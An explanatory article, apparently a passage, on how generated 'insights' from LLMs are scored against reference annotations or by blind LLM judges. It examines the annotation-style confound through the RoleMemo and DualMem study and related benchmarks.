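# Blind LLM judges as a test of the quality of generated insights

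## Generated insights, reference annotations and LLM judges

A large language model (LLM) can read a long conversation or a set of records and write an interpretation of it, such as why a person behaved in a certain way or what a run of failures has in common. Researchers call these interpretations insights, and usually assess their quality by comparing each one with an answer somebody prepared in advance. Another method uses a blind LLM judge, a second model that rates each insight against written criteria without seeing the prepared answer or knowing which system produced the insight.

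### Facts and insights

An insight interprets evidence by supplying a motive, pattern or cause that the evidence does not state outright, whereas a fact only repeats what is there. An insight must be true to its source evidence, which may be a conversation, an interview transcript, a table or a log.

*From Facts to Insights* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from psychological counselling. In the source evidence, a woman missed choir because of treatment for tuberculosis, and her neighbours have been avoiding her lately. The insight is that she withdraws for fear of stigma rather than from physical discomfort. Neither fact mentions fear or stigma, so a reader has to combine them and infer the reason. The insight changes the counsellor's response from asking whether her symptoms have improved to asking how it felt when the neighbours began to keep away.

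The boundary is less clear in practice. *InsightEval* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for programs that analyse business tables, sorts insights into six types, from description to diagnosis and recommendation. One of its descriptive insights is that a certain employee has raised far more incident tickets than other callers. This insight compares counts and requires much less interpretation than the stigma example.

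Models now write insights in several lines of work, including memory for AI agents, which are programs built on an LLM that act over many steps or conversations. An agent's history soon outgrows what the model can use well at one time, so a memory system condenses it into notes. Zhang and colleagues' system, designed for agents that play a character, stores facts alongside what they mean from the character's point of view. For example, a psychologist's memory would record a user's late-night gaming as behavioural fatigue, whereas a neutral memory would record just the gaming.

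Researchers also use models to interpret interviews. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) prompted five models to write one sentence about each of 712 excerpts from interviews with eight mathematics teachers. The sentence had to convey what the speaker was trying to express, without repeating or summarising the wording. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) used two-hour interviews with residents of China about their hopes and worries, and asked models to name the three human values, such as security, that each person expressed most strongly.

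Engineers want insights about the agents themselves. An agent leaves a log, or trace, of its reasoning steps and tool calls, and a company may hold thousands of traces that no one has time to read. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across such a collection. A typical finding concerns "silent computation failures". In most of the wrong answers that relied on Python, the code ran without error but implemented the wrong mathematical model. Cross-checking missed the mistake because it only tested consistency within that model. Each trace records that the code ran, but finding the common cause requires interpreting many traces together.

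The word "insight" fits research ideas more loosely. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) gave models a set of background papers and asked for research questions. To write one, a model has to infer what the literature lacks. That inference is an interpretation of the papers, but the output is a question rather than a claim.

### Who writes the reference annotations

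A reference annotation is an insight written in advance for a given piece of evidence and used as the correct answer in scoring. Many papers call it ground truth, a term that suggests more certainty than the procedures for producing it can justify.

Kostina and colleagues' reference is the closest to traditional human annotation. Six experts, including anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, independently read each of twelve interviews, and a majority vote combined their readings into one list of three values per interview. Zhu and colleagues had a model draft questions, answers and insights for each table, then people checked the drafts and removed invalid or misleading ones. For Sinhahajari and colleagues, the reference is the question that a published paper set out to answer. Human authors chose that question, but models reconstructed its wording from the paper's citations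 and contributions. For one of Manglik and colleagues' references, the judge pooled the findings of all the systems under comparison and grouped them into a single set. They note that coverage of such a set is not an independent measure.

Zhang and colleagues used the LLM DeepSeek-V3.2 to write all of their dataset, RoleMemo. The model first generated insights that suited a given character. For each insight, it then invented two mundane facts that would support it and a question that calls for it, and finally wrote a long chat about an everyday topic in which the facts come up in passing. An interview analyst starts from the transcript and looks for a meaning, whereas the model started from the insight and built the evidence around it. The reference insight should therefore fit the evidence, but the procedure doesn't ensure that it is the only one that fits.

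The case of the woman with tuberculosis shows why that matters. One of the systems in the paper answered that she was probably feeling down after being ill for so long and might be developing depression. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a misreading because the reference annotation gives stigma as the cause. But the two facts don't rule out low mood after a long illness, and a careful counsellor might want to ask about both mood and stigma.

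Sometimes two readings of the same excerpt differ but don't conflict. In one excerpt from Han and colleagues, a teacher checks what the interviewer is asking and then defines critical thinking in mathematics as applying what one has learned to a new situation. One model's sentence gave the definition, and another's said that the teacher was checking the question. Both describe something the teacher did, but a reference annotation with room for one sentence would have to leave one of them out.

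Kostina and colleagues argue that disagreement is inherent in this kind of work because values overlap, people voice them indirectly, and analysts differ in training and background. Agreement among their six experts was 0.389 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They also consider such disagreement useful because discussion among analysts reveals each one's personal bias. Zhu and colleagues add that the value of an insight varies with the user, and describe their annotations as "representative rather than exhaustive". Sinhahajari and colleagues similarly say that one set of papers can support many good research questions. A generated insight that matches no reference may therefore be wrong, or it may be sound but missing from the annotations.

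### Three ways to score an insight

The simplest method measures similarity to a reference and needs no judge. Zhang and colleagues use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. For each question, the memory system retrieves its ten most relevant entries. A reference insight counts as recalled if its cosine with at least one of these entries is 0.7 or more. The score is the share of reference insights recalled.

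Zhu and colleagues compare in both directions. Let *G* be the set of reference insights, *I* the set of generated ones, and *S* a measure of how well two insights match. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\max_{i \in I} S(g,i), \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\max_{g \in G} S(i,g).$$

Recall matches each reference to the closest generated insight, while precision matches each generated insight to the closest reference. The insight score in *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026), another benchmark for table analysis, uses only the recall direction, so adding false insights doesn't lower a system's score. Precision penalises false insights, but it also penalises true ones that the annotators missed. Zhu and colleagues therefore have three LLMs recheck unmatched insights, and count an insight as potentially novel if at least two accept it.

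The measure *S* can be a count of shared words or a rating from an LLM judge, which is a language model that a researcher prompts to rate or compare outputs. In this setup the judge sees the reference, and the prompt determines how much weight the reference carries. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) has the strictest version. Under its prompt, which contains a question, a reference and a candidate answer, the judge should accept the candidate only if its final answer is semantically equivalent to the reference. This suits a question with one answer, but for the woman who misses choir, the judge would have to reject the depression reading even if it would otherwise rate that reading highly.

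Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, wrote prompts in which the judge picks the better of two outputs. In one, the judge gets the reference as an example of a successful response, to help it check facts, and is told to discourage content that goes beyond it. In another, the judge only picks the output more similar to the reference, in style as well as meaning. The prompt in *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, is more permissive. It includes the reference as a guide and allows that other answers may be valid. Zhang and colleagues also give their judge a reference, but to evaluate the character's replies, not the insights behind them. Their prompt contains the character's profile, the user's question, a reference reply and the candidate reply.

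Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyEval*, give a reason to show the judge a reference. They score machine-written literature surveys, and they think a judge with only abstract criteria tends to be lenient and to give very different systems similarly high marks. A human-written survey on the same topic gives the judge a concrete standard for comparison. They leave the reference out when judging outlines, because an outline is much shorter than a full survey and conveys only the intended structure. They consider direct comparison with a human-written example too rigid for outlines and of little help in telling good ones from bad. Insights are even shorter than outlines, often a single sentence.

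The remaining method gives the judge a rubric and the source evidence, but no reference. A rubric is the written criteria and score levels that the judge applies. In *RubriX*, Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026) describe the common form, which has a short description for each score, typically from 1 to 5. The judge returns the score whose description fits best. Han and colleagues wrote such a rubric for human raters. On interpretive accuracy, a 1 or 2 means the sentence distorts the speaker's meaning or captures only part of it, and a 4 or 5 means it captures the intended idea faithfully. A rubric can also be a checklist. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), the judge reads the source, one output and a list of checks, answers each check yes or no, and by default passes the output only if every answer is yes.

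To evaluate insights, Zhang and colleagues give a blind LLM judge the character's profile, the relevant excerpts from the conversation, one candidate insight and the rubric. The table shows how the three methods would treat the tuberculosis case.

| Method | What the scorer receives | What it has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity to a reference | The candidate and the reference, as numbers or words; no judge's prompt unless an LLM does the matching | Is the candidate close to "fear of stigma, not physical discomfort"? |
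| Judge shown the reference | Instructions, the question, the reference and the candidate; often a rubric, sometimes the source evidence | Is the candidate equivalent to the stigma reading, or of similar quality? |
| Judge with rubric and evidence | Instructions, the rubric, the character's profile, the excerpts about choir and neighbours, and the candidate | Do the excerpts support the candidate, and does it say something specific about this woman? |

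Only the last method judges the depression reading on its own merits. It also gives the judge no example of a good answer, so the assessment depends entirely on the rubric and the judge's own interpretation of the evidence.

### What the judge does not see

A judge is reference-blind if it does not receive the reference annotations. It may still see the source evidence, and it usually needs to when judging insights, because checking whether an interpretation fits a conversation requires reading the conversation.

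A judge is method-blind if it is not told which system produced the output. In *SGHA* (2026), which tests systems that look for research problems, five LLM judges from different companies received every candidate in the same format, and the researchers used the key linking candidates to methods only after scoring. Manglik and colleagues took the same precaution with twelve human experts, who rated insights one at a time, in a fixed format, without being told which system had written each one.

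Hiding which method produced an output and hiding the reference guard against different errors. A method-blind judge that compares anonymous outputs with a reference can still reward resemblance to the reference. If the outputs are labelled "our method" and "baseline", a reference-blind judge can still favour one because of its label.

Some papers use "blind" in other senses, so a reader learns little from a claim that a judge was blind without knowing what the researchers withheld. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, call a judge blind when it lacks the source evidence and informed when it has it. In their example, a user asks the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the system answers that the three passages it retrieved do not establish the cost. A judge that sees only this answer finds nothing wrong with it. When given the passages,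 the same judge flags the answer because one of them states a price range per square foot. In this sense, the judge that rates insights for Zhang and colleagues is informed, although it is both reference-blind and method-blind. Paramasivam and Rajkumar also use the term "blind re-grading" when a grader is not told which score an example was meant to receive.

A system whose insights closely match the reference annotations may interpret evidence well, or it may have learned to write like the annotators (the annotation-style confound). The blind test checks whether an LLM judge still rates the insights as good interpretations of the evidence without seeing the reference annotations or the system's name.

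## How a system can match the annotations without better insights

The people or models that write reference annotations tend to use certain lengths and phrases, explain behaviour in certain terms, and mention some aspects of the evidence more often than others. A system that learns these habits will produce insights that resemble the references more closely, even if it understands the evidence no better.

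The annotation-style confound is the possibility that a system scores well because its output resembles the annotations in style, not because its insights are better. It arises only if the scoring method rewards this resemblance and the systems differ in how much of the style they share. If every system had trained on the same annotations, all the scores might be too high, but their order could still be right. A comparison between one system that has learned from the annotations and others that haven't is much harder to interpret.

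### Memorisation, topics and learning the task

A system can also score higher by repeating answers it saw during training, so researchers keep test items out of the training data. This doesn't remove the confound, because an annotator's habits also appear in items the system has never seen. In RoleMemo, Zhang and colleagues use 1,914 characters for training and 138 different ones for evaluation. A model can't have memorised the evaluation characters' insights, but it could still learn DeepSeek-V3.2's habits from the training characters, because DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote both groups from the same prompts.

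Testing a system on new subjects exposes overfitting to topics but may not expose overfitting to a style, because a style can carry over to new subjects. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three models write 200 texts each in languages such as Bemba, with instructions to vary topic and style. They measured how many character sequences the texts shared. Gemini 2.5 Pro's Bemba texts scored 35.8 on average against their closest matches among Gemini's other texts, which were on different topics, compared with 32.7 against the closest matches from GPT-4.1 and 32.0 against those from Claude Opus 4. The other two models' texts were also most similar to other texts by the same model. Xu and colleagues consider such signatures minimal in languages that models write well, so the effect is probably weaker in English.

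An insight task requires more than recording that a woman missed choir, and a memory system can learn from training examples to look for a motive. That is a legitimate improvement, and a good measure should reward it. But the system also learns the annotators' habits from the same examples. One way to separate the two is to ask whether the improvement would remain if another competent annotator, with different habits, had written the references.

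### How RoleMemo measures insight recall

RoleMemo has 2,052 personas from 23 fields, such as public-interest law and heritage preservation. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 26,636 insights for them, and the finished dataset has 20,244 queries. Answering a query may require identifying a hidden motive or a contradiction between someone's values and actions, making a moral judgement, or giving advice. One persona, an advocate for fairness within families, believes parents exploit self-sufficient children to benefit favoured siblings. The supporting facts are that the user works late to pay for tuition and that the family gives assets to a sibling. When the user asks why they are so exhausted, the reference reply is that their overtime is paying for the sibling's luxury.

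The prompt used to generate the insights specified a style as well as a task. It called for ideas specific to the persona, preferably with "counter-intuitive tension between surface phenomena and underlying truth", and for at least two steps of reasoning from at least two kinds of fact. A plain one-step explanation would rarely appear among the references, even if it was sound. Zhang and colleagues ran automated checks for other properties, such as whether an insight depends on the persona and whether a query requires the conversation history. Human reviewers largely agreed with the checks on a sample of 500 items. None of the checks tested whether a different insight would fit the same facts equally well.

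Zhang and colleagues call their similarity measure Insight Recall@10. One embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, both retrieves the ten entries for each query and compares them with the reference insights. If *G* is the set of reference insights for a query, *R* the ten retrieved entries and *e* the embedding, the score for that query is

$$\text{Recall@10} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_{r \in R} \cos\big(e(g), e(r)\big) \ge 0.7\right],$$

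where the bracket counts as 1 if at least one entry reaches the threshold of 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over all queries. The threshold makes small differences in wording matter. Two entries that make the same claim could have cosines of 0.69 and 0.71, and only the second would count. Zhang and colleagues inspected pairs in a pilot and chose 0.7 as the lowest value at which no pair with different meanings passed. The ranking of systems was stable for thresholds from 0.65 to 0.75. That stability doesn't rule out an effect of style, because resemblance in wording would raise a system's cosines whatever the threshold.

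They compared eight existing memory systems with their own, DualMem, which stores facts and insights separately and runs on a small model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one version, DualMem-SFT, to reproduce the facts and insights in RoleMemo (supervised fine-tuning), and another, DualMem-RL, by rewarding good results (reinforcement learning). The table shows both versions and three of the existing systems. Its last column is for a smaller test set written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of DeepSeek-V3.2. Among the existing systems, SimpleMem had the highest insight recall on the original set, and LightMem had the highest on the Claude-written one.

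| System | Trained on RoleMemo | Fact recall | Insight recall | Insight recall, Claude-written set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LightMem | No | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Mem0 | No | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| SimpleMem | No | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| DualMem-SFT | Yes | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| DualMem-RL | Yes | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Mem0 and DualMem differ little in fact recall, so DualMem's advantage lies almost entirely in the insights. But only DualMem was trained on RoleMemo. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each reference insight word by word, so it teaches DualMem both DeepSeek-V3.2's phrasing and its interpretations. The rise from 0.41 to 0.65 could reflect the learned phrasing or the learned interpretations.

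The gap in insight recall could also reflect the simpler fact that DualMem writes insights at all. The existing systems mostly store neutral facts and have no separate field for interpretation. The three in the table used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write their memories, so using the same model as the annotations was not enough to score well. Zhang and colleagues built an untrained version of DualMem and added insight prompts to two existing systems, but they reported reply quality for these, not insight recall on RoleMemo. Those recall figures would have shown how much of the gap disappears when a system is told to interpret.

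DualMem-RL is less exposed to the wording of the references. It started from the same base model as DualMem-SFT but skipped the fine-tuning, and its reward depended on how GPT-5.1 rated the quality of the character's replies. It still had higher insight recall than DualMem-SFT, which counts against copied phrasing as the only explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2's interpretation of a character could still have influenced DualMem-RL indirectly. GPT-5.1 also scores replies in the evaluation, where it is given a reference reply by DeepSeek-V3.2.

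The Claude-written set, with 20 new personas and 200 queries, comes closest to a change of annotator. If DualMem had mainly learned DeepSeek-V3.2's phrasing, its recall should have fallen on this set, but it rose. This is good evidence against a dependence on one model's wording. However, Claude followed the same protocol, so habits that come from the prompts, such as a preference for counter-intuitive explanations, would be present in both sets. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that performance on RoleMemo may partly reflect "alignment with the generator", and they added a blind judge to check the insights without the references.

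### Two insights about the same woman

The case of the woman with tuberculosis, who missed choir and whose neighbours avoid her, illustrates the problem. The reference insight is that her social withdrawal "stems from fear of stigma, not physical discomfort". Suppose two systems each store one insight about her. The two candidate insights below and their cosines are invented for illustration.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
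| --- | --- | --- |
| Insight | Social withdrawal stems from emotional discomfort, not physical illness. | She may be staying away so as not to infect the other singers, and may think the neighbours keep their distance for the same reason. |
| Cosine with the reference (invented) | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Counts as recalled | Yes | No |
| Score for the query | 1 | 0 |

Candidate A copies the reference's sentence pattern and several of its words but explains very little. "Emotional discomfort" could describe almost anyone who has stopped going out, and the explanation leaves out the neighbours. Candidate B connects both facts through a specific motive, which a counsellor could check by asking whether she thinks she is still infectious. The facts are compatible with both B and the stigma reading, so either may be wrong.

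Under Recall@10, A scores 1 and B scores 0. A third system that stored both would also score 1, so B would add nothing to its score. A higher threshold could exclude A, and the pilot inspection was an attempt to exclude pairs of this kind. B scores 0 only because the annotator didn't think of it, but a threshold low enough to admit B would also admit many insights that are merely on the same subject.

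### The same problem in other tasks

A researcher can find out how much a score depends on who wrote the reference by keeping the output fixed and changing the reference. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) does this with a benchmark in which people mark personal information, such as names and telephone numbers, in customer-service texts. Two annotators labelled nearly every text. When they disagreed and nobody adjudicated, the official reference used annotator A's version in 98.7% of cases. Against that reference, A's labels scored 91.6 on F1, which combines precision and recall, and B's scored 88.8. Against labels from independent expert reviewers, A's scored 86.7 and B's 86.8, so A's lead came from the reference.

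This is a stronger case than shared style because the official reference partly consisted of A's own answers. The disagreements were mostly about boundaries, such as whether a title belongs to a name. Annotators can differ much more over an interpretation, so a reference for insights could favour its author at least as much.

Research insights are closer to RoleMemo's. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models summaries of two earlier papers and asked them to predict the main insight of a later paper that built on both. To produce the reference insight, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the two earlier papers and explained how the later one combined them, and Gemini 3 Pro rewrote that explanation to stand alone. An LLM judge then rated each prediction's similarity to the reference from 1 to 10. The prompt instructs the judge not to treat a "reasonable extension" as the same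 idea, and to lower the rating of a statement that proposes a new direction. These rules are sensible for measuring similarity, but they mean that a model receives a low score if it draws a different and equally good idea from the two papers, even though *GIANTS* describes the reference as "just one of many possible subsequent ideas".

He-Yueya and colleagues then used such similarity ratings as the reward for training a 4-billion-parameter model. Its average score rose from 4.75 to 5.97, while the much larger Gemini 3 Pro scored 4.43. They conclude that this kind of synthesis doesn't improve with model size alone. Alternatively, the score may depend heavily on whether a model writes the expected kind of insight, which would also explain why Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than the small model did even before its training. They used one judge for training and another for testing to guard against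 a model that exploits the quirks of a single judge, but this doesn't rule out the alternative explanation, because both judges compare predictions with references from the same procedure.

Some of He-Yueya and colleagues' evidence doesn't depend on the references. A separate model, trained to predict which of two abstracts would be cited more, rated the trained model's insights above the untrained model's in 68% of pairs. Two doctoral students also found the trained model's insights conceptually clearer in a study of 15 pairs. Training on similarity therefore seems to have brought some real improvement. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, but this only supports the judge as a measure of similarity, because the people were also rating closeness to the reference. He-Yueya and colleagues suggest developing metrics that put conceptual novelty ahead of textual similarity.

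Annotation style includes the choice of what to mention, and a system can match that without copying any wording. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied systems that search documents and write reports with citations. The evaluation checks each report for "gold nuggets", questions and answers that human assessors recorded as the key information. One system, Crucible, first guesses its own list of nuggets and then writes a report to cover them. For a report on lawsuits against Bayer, one of its guesses exactly matched a gold nugget about how much a court had ordered the company to pay a particular plaintiff. Crucible didn't need leaked gold nuggets to do this, because the topic makes some questions easy to anticipate.

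To see how far this could go, Dietz and colleagues gave Crucible the actual gold nuggets, as if it had predicted them all. The share of nuggets covered rose by between 42% and 65%, depending on the length of the report, but the share of citations that supported their sentences did not improve. They also compared two reports on one topic themselves, one from the basic system and one from a version with both the gold nuggets and the evaluator's prompts, and were divided on which contained more relevant facts. Knowing what graders look for can also lead to better reports. One member of the team found the second report's citations more faithful, which Dietz and colleagues attribute to filtering with the evaluator's prompts. The evidence is limited because perfect prediction is an extreme case, the test had 19 report requests, and nuggets are facts rather than insights.

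Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) show in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* that individual annotators have their own styles, and that models can learn them. Four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each decision. They differed in habits such as the length of their explanations and their use of negation, quotation and words like "may". A classifier identified the annotator correctly 57% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50. A style may therefore be hard to see in any one insight but still affect a score averaged over thousands.

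Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned models on one annotator's labels and explanations. Compared with prompting, this improved both the match with that annotator's labels and the imitation of their explanations, the same mixture that makes RoleMemo's results ambiguous. They then trained the models further to prefer the target annotator's explanation over another annotator's equally valid explanation for the same item and label. For Qwen3, a classifier's confidence that the output came from the target annotator rose from 0.845 to 0.867, while label accuracy fell from 0.638 to 0.627. For Llama 3.2, confidence rose from 0.909 to 0.924 and accuracy stayed at 0.512. The gains are small, but they show that a model can resemble one annotator more closely without labeling more accurately. Two human evaluators ranked the further-trained system first on 50 samples, but their criteria included resemblance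 to the target annotator as well as coherence and grounding in the text, so the ranking doesn't separate style from quality.

### When matching the references is good evidence

Reference annotations can still be useful. If experts wrote them and they include nearly everything a good answer should contain, an answer that matches them is probably good, and one that doesn't is probably missing something.

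*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) is a careful version of this approach. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 questions with an ideal answer for each. One question quotes Othello's speech beginning "Excellent wretch" and asks how it shows his jealousy of Desdemona. The ideal answer is that it doesn't, because he has no suspicions yet and "wretch" was a term of tenderness. A response that misses this is wrong even if it is well written. Another question concerns the reply "Drop the lore man", which could be a request to hear the backstory or to leave it out. The ideal answer includes both readings.

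The scoring also reduces the influence of style. Assessors accept equivalent wordings, and for literary questions with several reasonable interpretations, they look for the points that the author considered necessary. They score coverage of the ideal answer separately from accuracy and relevance, so a sound point that the author left out can still earn credit for accuracy, though not for coverage. When GPT-5.6 Sol applied this rubric to the questions on literary analysis, responses averaged 84% for relevance, 37% for accuracy and 28% for coverage, differences that a single similarity score would have hidden.

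Human assessors and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 17 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.988. This shows that different judges can apply the ideal answers consistently. It is weaker evidence that those answers are complete, because the assessors and the model used the same answers, and the assessors came from the group that wrote them.

A large and varied set of references can help when no single answer can be complete. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026) scores answers to 50 questions in Khmer by comparing their wording with an average of 365 reference answers per question, from nine families of models. A model scored higher when its own answers were among the references, so the benchmark leaves those out when scoring it. The resulting ranking of models had a correlation of 0.94 with a native speaker's ratings. But the scores did little better than chance at identifying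 the better of two answers to the same question when both came from leading models. A method can therefore rank systems well over many questions and still be unreliable for judging a particular answer.

Matching the references is the strongest evidence of good insights when a question has few good answers, or when the references include most of them. The scoring must also accept different wordings, and no system should have had a special chance to learn the annotators' habits. RoleMemo meets these conditions only in part. Its facts often support more than one reading, a single model wrote the references, and the two systems with the highest recall had trained on the dataset. DualMem-RL's recall of 0.73 shows that it often produces an insight close to the one DeepSeek-V3.2 started from, but testing whether its insights are better would require also giving credit for sound insights missing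 from the references.

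## The blind-judge test step by step

A judge that rates each insight on its own can credit a sound interpretation that the annotators never wrote. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as this kind of judge in the test described in Appendix G of their paper.

### What GPT-5.1 receives and rates

The test covers the full evaluation set and reuses the insights that the systems had already written. GPT-5.1 rates one insight at a time. It receives the character's profile, the relevant excerpts from the conversation and the insight, but not the reference insight or the name of the system.

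Zhang and colleagues ran the judge at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each word is, and at 0 the model picks the most probable word. A second run should therefore give nearly the same scores. This doesn't make the scores more accurate, because a judge that misreads an insight will usually misread it the same way again.

GPT-5.1 scores each insight from 1 to 5 on three criteria:

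- Persona plausibility: the insight fits this character's identity, values and situation, and is not a generic statement.
- Evidential grounding: the insight follows from the excerpts, which neither contradict it nor leave it unsupported.
- Specificity: the insight is a substantive interpretation, not a platitude that would suit any character.

A high plausibility score means that the character might well read the evidence this way, even if the reading is wrong. In RoleMemo, an advocate for fairness within families blames a user's exhaustion on parents who favour a sibling. A doctor character might suspect a sleep disorder instead. Both readings could score 5 for plausibility, each judged against its own character.

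The two invented insights about the woman with tuberculosis show how this scoring differs from recall. The vague one, that she withdraws because of "emotional discomfort", passed the similarity threshold, but it should score low for specificity. The one about her fear of infecting the other singers failed the threshold, but it explains both facts and could score well on all three criteria.

Grounding can be hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues discuss a faulty insight that DualMem-RL wrote about a restorer of ancient manuscripts. The restorer had noticed that an old account book was deteriorating and had handled some koi before buying them. DualMem-RL concluded that the restorer learns about things through direct physical contact. But only handling the koi was a deliberate check, since the restorer noticed the book's deterioration by chance. The insight sounds specific and suits a restorer,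 so a judge would have to compare the two events closely to notice the mistake. GPT-5.1's scores for such known failures would have shown how closely it reads the evidence, but Zhang and colleagues give only averages.

### The systems and their scores

Zhang and colleagues left out most existing memory systems because they have no separate insights for the judge to rate. They included O-Mem and PreMem because changing the prompts was enough to make these two write insights. The modified versions, marked with an asterisk, both use DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with 685 billion parameters, to write their memories, while DualMem uses a model with 4 billion.

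The judge also rated the reference annotations, which Zhang and colleagues treat as an upper bound. The table gives the average scores.

| Criterion | O-Mem\* | PreMem\* | DualMem-SFT | DualMem-RL | Reference annotations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona plausibility | 4.25 | 4.30 | 4.58 | 4.62 | 4.67 |
| Evidential grounding | 4.29 | 4.26 | 4.55 | 4.60 | 4.70 |
| Specificity | 4.24 | 4.32 | 4.57 | 4.63 | 4.65 |
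| Average | 4.26 | 4.29 | 4.57 | 4.62 | 4.67 |

Both versions of DualMem beat both modified systems on every criterion. DualMem-RL averages 0.33 points more than PreMem\* and 0.05 points less than the reference annotations. The five averages span only 0.41 points on a 1-to-5 scale.

Very different patterns of scores could produce these averages. If GPT-5.1 gave only 4s and 5s, 29% of PreMem\*'s scores and 62% of DualMem-RL's would be 5s, and DualMem-RL's insights would usually be a little better. The same gap would appear if the two systems were equally good most of the time but one in nine of PreMem\*'s insights scored three points lower. DualMem-RL's main advantage would then be that it makes fewer serious mistakes. A table of how often each score occurred would distinguish these cases.

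The three criteria also produce very similar scores, which differ by at most 0.06 for any one source of insights. That is much less than the gap between DualMem and the modified systems. DualMem may be better on all three criteria by about the same amount, or GPT-5.1 may give each insight one overall rating and repeat it for each criterion. The scores for individual insights could help settle this, because a judge that applies the criteria separately should sometimes rate an insight as specific but poorly grounded.

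The gap does not isolate the effect of training, because O-Mem\* and PreMem\* also differ from DualMem in design and model size. A closer comparison would have been DualMem with the same small model but no training on RoleMemo. Zhang and colleagues built this version and reported an average of 4.02 for replies based on its memory, compared with 4.16 for DualMem-RL, but they did not include it in the blind test.

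### From the scores to "intrinsic quality"

Zhang and colleagues conclude that, since the judge does not see the annotations, the gap "reflects the intrinsic quality of DualMem's insights" and not their stylistic match to the training data. They give only one reason, but the conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The judge cannot reward a match with references that it cannot see. Zhang and colleagues state this, and withholding the references is enough to make it true of any direct comparison.
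2. The judge cannot favour a method that it is not told of. They state that GPT-5.1 was not told which system wrote an insight. They leave unstated the further assumption that it could not work this out from the text.
3. The judge has no other tie to the systems. They call GPT-5.1 an independent judge, but the independence they describe is only from the annotations. GPT-5.1 also supplied the reward for training DualMem-RL.
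4. The rubric measures the quality of an insight. They define the three criteria but do not argue that a good insight is one that scores well on them.
5. The judge does not itself prefer the annotation style. They leave this unstated, although without it the first premise doesn't rule out the annotation-style confound.

The last premise is necessary because a judge can favour a style without an example of it in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2's prompt for the reference insights called for ideas that were specific to the character and that a reader could derive from particular behaviour, and GPT-5.1's rubric rewards nearly the same properties. Insights should have these properties, so the overlap isn't a fault in itself. But a system trained on RoleMemo may learn the usual signs of these properties, such as a sharp contrast between appearance and hidden cause, more reliably than it learns to draw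 correct conclusions. If GPT-5.1 treats those signs as evidence of quality, it will reward the annotation style even though it has never seen an annotation.

A simple model shows how this could create a gap. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that either accepts or rejects each output, and take human judgement as the standard. Applied to insights, let $\theta$ be the true share of sound insights, $q_1$ the probability that the judge accepts a sound one, and $q_0$ the probability that it rejects an unsound one. The expected share of accepted insights is then

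$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{p}] = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Suppose 60% of the insights from each of two systems are sound, and the judge accepts 90% of the sound ones from both. It accepts 30% of the first system's unsound insights but 50% of the second's, because it finds the second system's writing style convincing. The judge will then accept 66% of the first system's insights and 74% of the second's. The second system appears eight percentage points better, although the two are equally good. Hiding the references and the systems' names would not change this result.

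An imperfect judge is good enough to compare two systems if it makes each kind of error at about the same rate for both. If the rates were identical, it would rank the systems correctly but understate the difference between them. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, for example, a true difference of ten points would appear as six.

When people have labelled enough insights to estimate the error rates, a researcher can correct the score:

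$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In the example, this formula gives 60% for both systems, but only if the researcher estimates $q_0$ separately for each. A single estimate of 0.6 for both, halfway between the two true values, would give corrected scores of 52% and 68%, doubling the false gap from eight points to 16.

The results for the two versions of DualMem provide some evidence against a simple bias. DualMem-SFT learned from the wording of the reference insights but had no reward from GPT-5.1, and it leads PreMem\* by 0.28 points. DualMem-RL had the reward but did not learn to reproduce that wording, and it leads by 0.33, so neither the wording nor the reward can explain both leads. Bias could still explain them if each version had a different one, or if the two shared a cause. One possible shared cause is that both trained on characters and conversations that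 DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote from the same prompts. The untrained version of DualMem would not have helped to separate this cause from a real improvement in interpretation, but a version trained on material from different annotators might.

### What the published scores leave open

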